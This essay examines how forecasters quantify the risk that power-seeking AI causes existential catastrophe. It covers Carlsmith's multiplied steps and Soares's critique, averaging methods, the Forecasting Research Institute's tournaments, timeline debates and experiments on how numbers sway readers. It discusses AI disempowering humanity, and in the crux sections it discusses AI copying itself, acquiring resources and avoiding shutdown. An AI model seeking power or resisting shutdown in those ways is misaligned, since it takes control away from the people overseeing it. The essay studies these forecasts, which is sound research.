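Some evidence suggests that people give lower answers when they multiply the probabilities of each step. The superforecasters' median estimates for the steps multiply to about 0.2%, but their median estimate for the whole chain was 1%. This comparison is a little unfair, because the median of many people's products needn't equal the product of their medians. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65% was also higher than the 44% product of his estimates for the steps, though the overall estimate may include other routes to catastrophe.

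### Soares's critique and Carlsmith's reply

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI filled in his own numbers for the shortened, three-step version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 35% | 95% |
| AI in use causes an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
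| **All three** | **5%** | **77%** |

Soares then guessed at the six-step version and got 69%, eight points lower for the same claim split into more steps. Carlsmith's two versions both gave about 5%, but he had deliberately made them consistent, so their agreement isn't an independent check.

The largest gap is in the last row, and both men could explain it. Soares thought that very few AI systems would be powerful enough to do $1 trillion of damage but too weak to kill everyone. If he was right, the fifth step of the longer version is almost certain once the fourth has happened. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this point and had been considering changing his fifth number because of it.

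They also disagreed about whether an early disaster would make people more careful. Soares pointed to Covid-19, which he called a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and bet that governments still wouldn't end dangerous virus research. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Arguing about these examples was more useful than arguing about their overall risk estimates of 5% and 77% would have been.

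Soares's objection to the structure is harder to answer. He imagined someone who thinks humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), safe AI turns out to be fairly easy to build (75%) and researchers take the problem seriously (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. The estimates are as moderate as Carlsmith's, but here multiplying them makes disaster look likely. Carlsmith's appendix had also restated his argument in terms of survival, but in his version humanity survives if any one of the steps to catastrophe fails to happen. This gives a 95% chance of survival, which is equivalent to his original 5% chance of catastrophe.

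Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several things to happen, and that anyone who makes such a claim should multiply the probabilities. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack. He thought that an AI catastrophe required at least two steps, since somebody has to build the AI and it then has to defeat us, and that three was close to the minimum. By contrast, humanity might survive even if some of Soares's three conditions were not met, for instance if a mediocre research community solved an easy version of the problem. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith had already told another critic that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things it requires.

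Carlsmith's answer deals with the charge that he padded the argument, but it doesn't show that his conditional probabilities are high enough. Writing out both a route to catastrophe and a route to survival helps forecasters catch errors. If the two totals don't add up to about 100%, at least one of them is wrong.

### Are the steps too likely instead?

Thorstad made the opposite criticism. He wanted a stronger case for instrumental convergence, and he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. His paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical attempts to show that AI will seek power. One of those attempts is a model that Soares helped to write.

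If those attempts fail, the third step loses some of its support. But an unproven claim isn't necessarily 99.9% likely to be false, so Thorstad still needs an argument for his 0.1%. Multiplying small probabilities also produces extreme confidence that the catastrophe won't happen. If there were even a 1% chance that Soares's 77% was right, the risk would be at least 0.77%, more than 30,000 times Thorstad's figure. Thorstad could rightly reply that not every alarming view deserves a 1% chance, but his total leaves almost no room for error in his own reasoning.

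The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about each of the first three steps and much less worried about each of the last three. They mostly doubted that dangerous AI would defeat everyone, rather than that somebody would build it. Their disagreement made Carlsmith somewhat more skeptical of his own view, though the arguments in their reviews didn't move him much. They gave the last step 40% and he gave it 95%, which alone changes the total by more than a factor of two. He thought that step was largely a question of ethics, and no evidence about AI could settle it.

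### How an average cut the risk sixfold

One way to handle answers this far apart is to combine them. Alex Bates, a health economist who wrote under the name Froolow, did this in 2022 for an essay contest. The charitable fund behind the contest had suggested it would change direction if someone persuaded it that the risk was as low as 3%.

Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums that discuss AI risk. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps but had no 2070 deadline, and Bates assumed in the calculation that advanced AI would arrive. In each of 5,000 runs, a Monte Carlo simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers. About half the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about one in twenty gave 50% or more. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%.

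The arithmetic mean of the same runs was 9.6%. Bates had used the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, you convert each of the n probabilities to odds, multiply the odds, take the nth root, and convert the result back to a probability. Very small probabilities pull this average down far more than they pull down the arithmetic mean. If a 20% risk and a 0.01% risk are equally likely, the arithmetic mean is 10% and the geometric mean of the odds is 0.5%.

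One commenter illustrated the problem with two biased coins, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. A fair coin decides which of them you toss. The chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is 9.9%. The chance of tails also comes out at 9.9%, so the two don't add up to 100%. Bates replied that the essay had used the geometric mean of the odds, not the probabilities, which does give 50% here, and corrected the wording. But averaging the odds gives the right answer only because the example is symmetrical. With the risks of 20% and 0.01%, it gives about five catastrophes in a thousand repetitions, when there would be about 100.

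Another commenter objected to mixing different people's answers. If one person gives each of six steps 10% and another gives each step 99%, multiplying their answers produces totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation instead picks each answer from either person at random, the average falls to 2.6%, because nearly every run includes at least one of the 10% answers. Random picking treats the answers as unrelated, but someone who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the others too.

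In reply to such comments, Bates published the figures needed to separate the two choices.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

The choice of mean changes the result by a factor of six or more and determines whether it falls below the fund's 3%, while mixing the answers changes it by less than a factor of two.

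The arithmetic mean is the right one for deciding how much to spend on prevention. To find the expected loss, we multiply the damage by the probability of catastrophe in each possible world and average the results, so a few very dangerous worlds can account for most of it. Commenters cited the forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla, who found that the geometric mean of the odds usually works better for combining forecasts from people who have each weighed all the evidence. Sevilla recommended the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions can't all be true, which fits Bates's description of the runs as different worlds we might live in.

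Bates thought both averages were defensible but that the spread mattered more. Knowing whether the risk is 1% or 50% would be valuable, since the two call for different plans. But the simulation often produces a low result only because it drew one skeptic's answer, which isn't evidence that half of all possible futures are safe.

### Steps with a record behind them

Recent models mostly apply the method to narrower risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), from SaferAI, contains nine models of cyberattacks that use AI. The modellers break each attack into steps from a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. They use past cases and reports on current threats to estimate what the risk would be without AI. Experts then judge how much an AI with a given benchmark score would help at each step, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines their answers. According to *Quantitative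 AI risk assessment*, the goal is to make concrete claims about the probability that losses will exceed a given amount.

Starting from a record of real attacks removes part of the bias. If experts underestimate the probability of each of five steps by a fifth, they will underestimate the probability of the whole attack by about two-thirds. But if they make the same mistake with and without AI, their estimate of how many times more likely AI makes the attack will still be right.

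SaferAI also writes its models as Bayesian networks, diagrams that specify how the probability of each event depends on others. A modeller could include carelessness in such a network as a common cause of several steps, which would fix the error in the careless-world example. But the modeller still has to think of the common cause and estimate its effects, and nine scenarios can't cover every route to a damaging attack. Murray and colleagues say their methodology could extend to other AI risks, including loss of control, where there are no past cases to set a baseline.

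The links between tests and real attacks are also weak. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI defended splitting the risk into steps because an explicit structure "makes disagreements clear", but conceded that relying on only two benchmarks was probably the main limitation. Some of its experts had complained that the benchmark task they saw had little to do with the step they had to estimate.

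The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also uses Bayesian networks, with phishing as a case study. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* converts tests of AI's hacking skills into estimates of risk. It describes these estimates as highly uncertain because the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary.

These models draw on past cases, which Narayanan and Kapoor say extinction forecasts lack. In Carlsmith's argument, the fourth step is the most likely to gain such cases, since AI systems could seek power and do far less than $1 trillion of damage. Even a good record of those incidents would be little help in estimating the fifth step, where Soares and the superforecasters disagree most.

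## Do numbers show two camps what they disagree about?

Comparing Carlsmith's reviewers step by step shows where their numbers differ, but not whether they would have agreed after discussing them. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether discussion leads to agreement, first with a large tournament and then with a small group of people chosen because they disagreed.

### The tournament

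The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or other threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

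In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor later used the tournament to argue that such estimates are based on speculation.

Some readers thought the participants hadn't tried hard enough. Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that two months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was not enough. One participant wrote that team discussion had dwindled.

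### Eleven against eleven

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's second attempt, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

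The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read Karnofsky's writing on AI and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which both tried to summarize the other's view and find cruxes.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of even this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out.

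Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since both groups could summarize most of each other's arguments. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Soares and Carlsmith had the same dispute over whether survival or catastrophe requires a long list of conditions.

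### How to score a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the best into forecasting questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants gave the probability of each event and what their estimate of the risk would be if it happened. From these two numbers and a participant's current estimate of the risk, the researchers could calculate what that estimate would be if the event didn't happen.

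The first score measures how much the answer would tell one person. If *p* is their estimate of the risk, their uncertainty is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The score is the share of this uncertainty that learning the answer would remove on average. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25%, and the answer to a question has a 20% chance of lowering that to 6.2% and an 80% chance of raising it to 29.7%. Their uncertainty is 0.81 bits now and would average 0.77 bits afterwards, so the question scores about 5%. A question can therefore score low even if one of its possible answers would change the person's estimate a lot.

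A question scores zero if neither answer would change a participant's estimate of the risk. The best question on the list scored 5.3% for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic. In the study's public data, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a skeptic called Eve put the risk at 3% and would have kept that estimate after a wave of deadly, AI-assisted cyberattacks.

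The second score measures how much the answer to a question would reduce two people's disagreement. The highest-scoring question asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. These are the answers from the pair on whom the question had a typical effect, a skeptic the researchers call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

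| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the 15% and 31.5% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.17%. The expected gap is then

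0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The best question would close one point of a gap of almost 23. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

Even that point depends on whose forecast of the evaluators' findings you use. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points, but with Yael's 31.5% it stays at 22.7. Consistent forecasters can't expect their own estimate to fall on average, so all of the expected narrowing comes from Blake and Yael disagreeing about what the evaluators will find. If they had agreed about that, the expected gap couldn't have shrunk, however important the finding was. The tournament's two groups had often agreed about the near future, which helps explain why the search was so hard.

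The skeptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect the answer to any question to change those estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises their estimate to 1%.

### What scored well and what didn't

The table gives median scores for five of the questions. The last column is for the typical pair on each question.

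| Event by 2030 | Uncertainty removed, concerned | Uncertainty removed, skeptics | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | Shrinks 5.35% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% | Shrinks 2.11% |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | Shrinks 0.57% |
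| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% | Shrinks 0.09% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% | Grows 10.33% |

If alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, became less worried, the concerned group would too, but most skeptics wouldn't change their estimates at all. For each group, the most informative event by 2030 would be a change of mind among people it already trusted.

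The numbers also exposed a disagreement that cut across the two camps, over whether very fast economic growth would raise or lower the risk. The concerned group gave a median 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. That gap looks like an obvious crux, but arguing only about growth would have missed the disagreement about risk. When the researchers asked, ten participants said such growth would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said neither. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

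But these answers weren't very stable. One question was about two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a second version, the median was 17%, which was below their usual estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet policy was the most common reason they gave for changing them during the project.

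The wording of the best question was also ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether "avoiding shutdown" meant starting a new copy when one stops, or breaking into secure data centers, which is far harder. Blake and Yael may have understood the phrase differently.

### The date in the question

Much of the disagreement was about when things would go wrong. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The skeptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the human population falling by half and most people's lives becoming miserable.

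| First bad outcome from AI | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. Skeptics argued that some important tasks would keep needing people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. Some of them also considered their own risk estimates alarmingly high.

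A question that stops at 2100 makes the groups look further apart than they are. But nobody has a track record of forecasting centuries ahead, so their agreement about the next thousand years may only mean that both groups find the distant future worrying. They remained far apart on this century, even about less extreme disasters. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the skeptics gave 1%.

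### Different views of how the world works

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement wasn't specifically about AI. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and elaborate predictions usually fail, while concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would soon die out, and the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something smarter.

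This is a plausible reading of what participants wrote, but the study didn't test it. Commenters on the institute's summary pointed out that a general difference in worldview should show up beyond AI, and that nobody had checked whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever their temperament. Another replied that if a long argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, that is a strong sign the argument isn't good enough.

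Even the best crux had a small score, so none of these short-term questions accounts for much of the gap by itself. But this doesn't establish a clash of worldviews, because the researchers scored questions one at a time, and several surprises together might change people's minds much more.

### Three timelines side by side

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil had more in common than the institute's two groups. In *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Habryka, 2023), the three forecasters held a three-hour written discussion on LessWrong, with Oliver Habryka asking questions. They began by giving their median estimates of the time until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

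Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from Cotra's framework and Davidson's extension of it, so they could compare inputs. Kokotajlo thought the compute requirement was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra did, partly because he put less weight on the human brain and on long training horizons. Cotra replied that she now agreed with him on both points. She still expected more delay, because AI was bad at learning new skills from a few examples and at coping with strange inputs, and because useful products had appeared about two years later than she expected. Kokotajlo felt that they "agree qualitatively but disagree quantitatively", and Cotra thought this was basically right.

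Kokotajlo and Cotra could then say roughly how much they still disagreed. Kokotajlo didn't believe that GPT-4 was ten years and four orders of magnitude of training compute away from an AI that could do a remote engineer's job at ten times human speed. Cotra pointed out that four orders of magnitude was less than two GPT generations, and thought that gap sounded about right.

Erdil disagreed about the structure. He gave a 50% chance that something like Davidson's model captured most of what mattered. He would roughly agree with Cotra if it did, but otherwise he saw no clear path to such AI and expected a much longer wait. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such AI within 40 years is 80% if the model is right and 20% if it is wrong. Weighted equally, these give an overall chance of 50%, so the median is 40 years, even though Erdil roughly agrees with Cotra about the model itself.

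The three medians showed how large the disagreement was, but only the discussion showed that Erdil's median came from doubt about the model. The discussion also exposed an assumption the medians had hidden. When Habryka asked whether the forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, Kokotajlo admitted assuming a delay of no more than a year.

In the comments on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo proposed a test that he and Erdil had worked out over dinner. Kokotajlo designs AI experiments but doesn't write code, so the test was whether AI could replace the engineers he needed. He thought it probably could within 4 years, while Erdil thought it probably couldn't within 15. Yudkowsky and Christiano had struggled to find a test this clear in 2021.

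Cotra later reported that her timelines had become substantially shorter, mainly because AI performance on tasks lasting a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. She had also expected an assistant that could book flights and do her shopping, and it hadn't arrived. If it had, she wrote, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo cared much less about such assistants, so the two had found another crux, which their headline numbers didn't show.

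### Who has been right so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts had done about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, and that language models did much better than forecasters anticipated on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had expected in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given the AI results that occurred an average probability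 of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

The institute now runs LEAP, a continuing panel that asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. The writer Benjamin Todd joined it in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
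| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

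Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Most forecasters were right, though, to expect little effect on employment or economic output by now.

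These misses aren't independent, because forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue can all be wrong together when AI in general improves faster than its old trend. Todd blames much of the error on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. The record is good evidence that superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress in this period, but weaker evidence about whose forecasts will be right in the next one.

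It is even weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. In the 2023 study, the skeptics gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's 10%. If that happened, the skeptics' median estimate of the risk would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group's would be 20%, slightly lower than if it didn't. So before any of these results came in, both groups had indicated that a breakthrough in mathematics would hardly change their views on risk.

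Faster AI progress should matter more to skeptics who thought dangerous AI was centuries away than to those who doubt that AI would want to kill everyone, or could. If someone put a 12% chance on disaster in the 22nd century mainly because they expected AI to take that long, they should now move some of that probability into this century.

When the institute published the collaboration in 2024, it left open how much a group's accuracy on the 2030 questions should count in favor of its forecast for 2100. Todd's comparison can't settle this because it covers only capabilities, revenue and economic effects. Even if evaluators determined whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, Blake and Yael would, by their own estimates, still be 19 or 30 points apart, depending on the answer.

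## Do numbers sharpen judgement or only make it more persuasive?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's studies, the same people wrote numbers and read each other's. Other researchers have studied writing and reading separately, by asking people for estimates in different formats or by showing them a figure that somebody else chose. Most of these experiments are about subjects other than AI, such as hotels, hostages or wheat harvests. They show how people tend to treat numbers on those subjects, but not how large the effects would be for a forecast of AI catastrophe.

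### An equation that meant nothing

One experiment comes close to testing the laundering objection. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two published research abstracts from 0 to 100, one about how islanders share food and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson randomly chose one of the two abstracts and added a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense there, but it raised the rating by 4.7 points on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

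| Field of degree | People | Average rise in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Only the last two rows differ from zero by more than chance would explain. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that training in mathematics protects people from the effect, but did not test this. In a 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, irrelevant neuroscience similarly made explanations more satisfying to most people, but not to neuroscientists.

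This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's worry, at least for readers without technical training, and *AI 2027* probably had many of those. But readers may give a higher rating for quality without believing the conclusion. The equation in a timeline model is also relevant to the model's subject, so a reader who doubts it can check it.

### When only one side gets a number

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, ran 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 people. Participants typically chose between two options, each better in one respect, and the researchers randomly varied which respect they described with numbers. In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a cheaper hotel and a higher-rated one. When prices were shown as numbers and ratings as rows of stars, 33% chose the higher-rated hotel, compared with 52% when ratings were shown as numbers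 and prices as rows of dollar symbols.

The team found the same result with other choices, some involving real money. In one, participants hired a worker and earned a bonus that depended on the worker's performance. They earned 6% less when the less useful of two test scores was the one they saw as a number.

In the experiment most relevant to forecasting, two thousand people used probabilities to decide which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% chance of advancing through the company and a 70% chance of staying, and the other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. Some participants saw phrases such as "almost certain" in place of the percentages and were told the exact percentage each phrase stood for.

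| How participants saw the chances | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both in words | 32.7% |
| Both as numbers | 27.9% |
| Only advancement as a number | 44.2% |
| Only staying as a number | 21.8% |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. Numbers clearly changed people's choices only when the competing consideration had no number. Chang and colleagues attribute this mainly to numbers being easier to compare. That is a different problem from the laundering objection, because it can occur even if nobody thinks the numbers are better supported than the words.

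The effect persisted when participants saw a range instead of a single figure, so forecasters may not prevent it by publishing a wide range of dates. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, whereas in Eriksson's experiment people with technical degrees were the ones who resisted.

Discussions of AI often express some considerations in numbers and others in words. A reader might see a model's median of 2030 next to a sentence warning that governments could intervene, and give the warning too little weight. Davidson and Lifland partly avoid this when they turn such considerations into an adjusted forecast, because any resulting delay then has a number too. The same imbalance arises when someone weighs a 10% chance of extinction against benefits described only in words.

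Numbers can also distract people from the question. *When and why people perform mindless math* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2022) reports three preregistered studies with 3,193 people, which found that numbers tempted people to calculate when the answer needed no calculation. Increasing a problem's numerical demands led to fewer correct answers.

### More cautious readers

US intelligence agencies have long defended vague language by saying that numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". If they are right, a decision-maker who reads "65%" would be more willing to act than one who reads "likely". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 208 national security officials, mostly military officers, and 1,458 people recruited online. Participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces,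 with the chances given in words or as percentages. They rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

The numbers lowered support for acting by 0.45 points in the online group and by a statistically insignificant 0.10 among the officials. Each member of a second group of 199 officials read only one version of the hostage scenario. Average support for acting was 4.5 with numbers and 5.3 with words, while average support for waiting was 4.1 with numbers and 3.1 with words. Both differences are about half a standard deviation.

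Friedman and colleagues don't know why numbers had this effect. One possible reason is that readers given words pictured a safer raid than readers given numbers. The hostage scenario described civilian casualties as either "unlikely" or 35% likely, and an earlier study that the researchers cite found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. This explanation would weaken the claim that numbers themselves make people careful, but strengthen Kent's case against relying on words.

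The same thing may have happened before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

The hostage result applies only partly to AI. Both versions of the scenario included a warning that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. Cotra and Carlsmith gave similar warnings, but the experiment doesn't show how people react to "10%" in a headline without such a warning.

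### Do AI forecasts move people?

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes a survey experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how 2,440 US adults reacted to dates in AI forecasts. Some participants read that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, others read 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. Earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Reading any of the forecasts raised concern about unemployment when the researchers combined the three groups given dates, but it didn't change policy preferences.

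UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that 2060 was the only date that, by itself, significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable. If so, participants were judging the number against their existing beliefs instead of accepting it because it was precise. But the survey took place in March 2024, and participants read a short account of expert predictions, not a quantitative model. An impressive model might have persuaded more of them.

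No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned readers to see a probability of AI catastrophe in words or in numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk but had no control group. The audience was also unusual, since its average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5% before the talk, compared with 16.2% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. A registered trial with 1,500 planned participants, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, received ethics approval from Cornell in June 2026 and may provide better evidence.

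### Less careful authors

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser also asked people to produce probabilities. The 208 officials and another 1,561 people online answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Participants had to judge how sure to be and express this either as a percentage or with one of seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certain".

The people using percentages did worse than those using phrases. Their squared errors were 14% larger among the officials and 11% larger among the online participants, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The officials' percentages were 26 points away from 50% on average, compared with 19 points for the phrases. The gap in errors shrinks to 6% and 4% if one converts the phrases into numbers using the earlier study of how people read them. The gap also came mostly from the weakest participants, and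 those who scored above the median showed no significant difference.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested how much accuracy skilled forecasters gain from the extra precision of numbers. They took 888,328 forecasts about world events by 1,832 volunteers, rounded each to the middle of a broad category, and measured how much the squared error grew. Seven categories correspond to a list of phrases like the one above, three to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two to saying only whether an event is likely or unlikely.

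| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

These are median increases in error. The superforecasters' percentages are large partly because their errors were very small to begin with. Even so, the average superforecaster could make use of about 11 categories, more than twice Kent's five. Practice and an hour of training were associated with more useful precision, while education and mathematical ability made almost no difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill.

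The result was less encouraging for forecasts below 14% or above 86%. Rounding them reduced the median error slightly across all forecasters but raised the average error. Among superforecasters, it raised the median error by 32%. Carlsmith's original 5% and both groups' medians in the 2022 tournament fall in this range. Whether the difference between 3% and 7% means anything depends heavily on who is forecasting.

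It also depends on whether skill at short-term questions carries over to forecasts of AI catastrophe. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and they could learn from the results. Forecasters of AI catastrophe get no such feedback, and the public survey on extinction, which used two question formats, suggests that estimates made without practice can be unstable.

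Training may at least reduce ordinary overconfidence. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

### When splitting an estimate helps

People who build an explicit model usually have to estimate several inputs instead of one answer. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested whether this makes people more accurate. They randomly assigned 280 people either to guess a quantity outright or to estimate its parts, which the researchers then combined. For seven of the ten quantities, the table gives the typical factor by which people were wrong, so 1 would be perfect.

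| Quantity | Guessed outright | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest | 46 | 6.9 |
| Men's trousers made per year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

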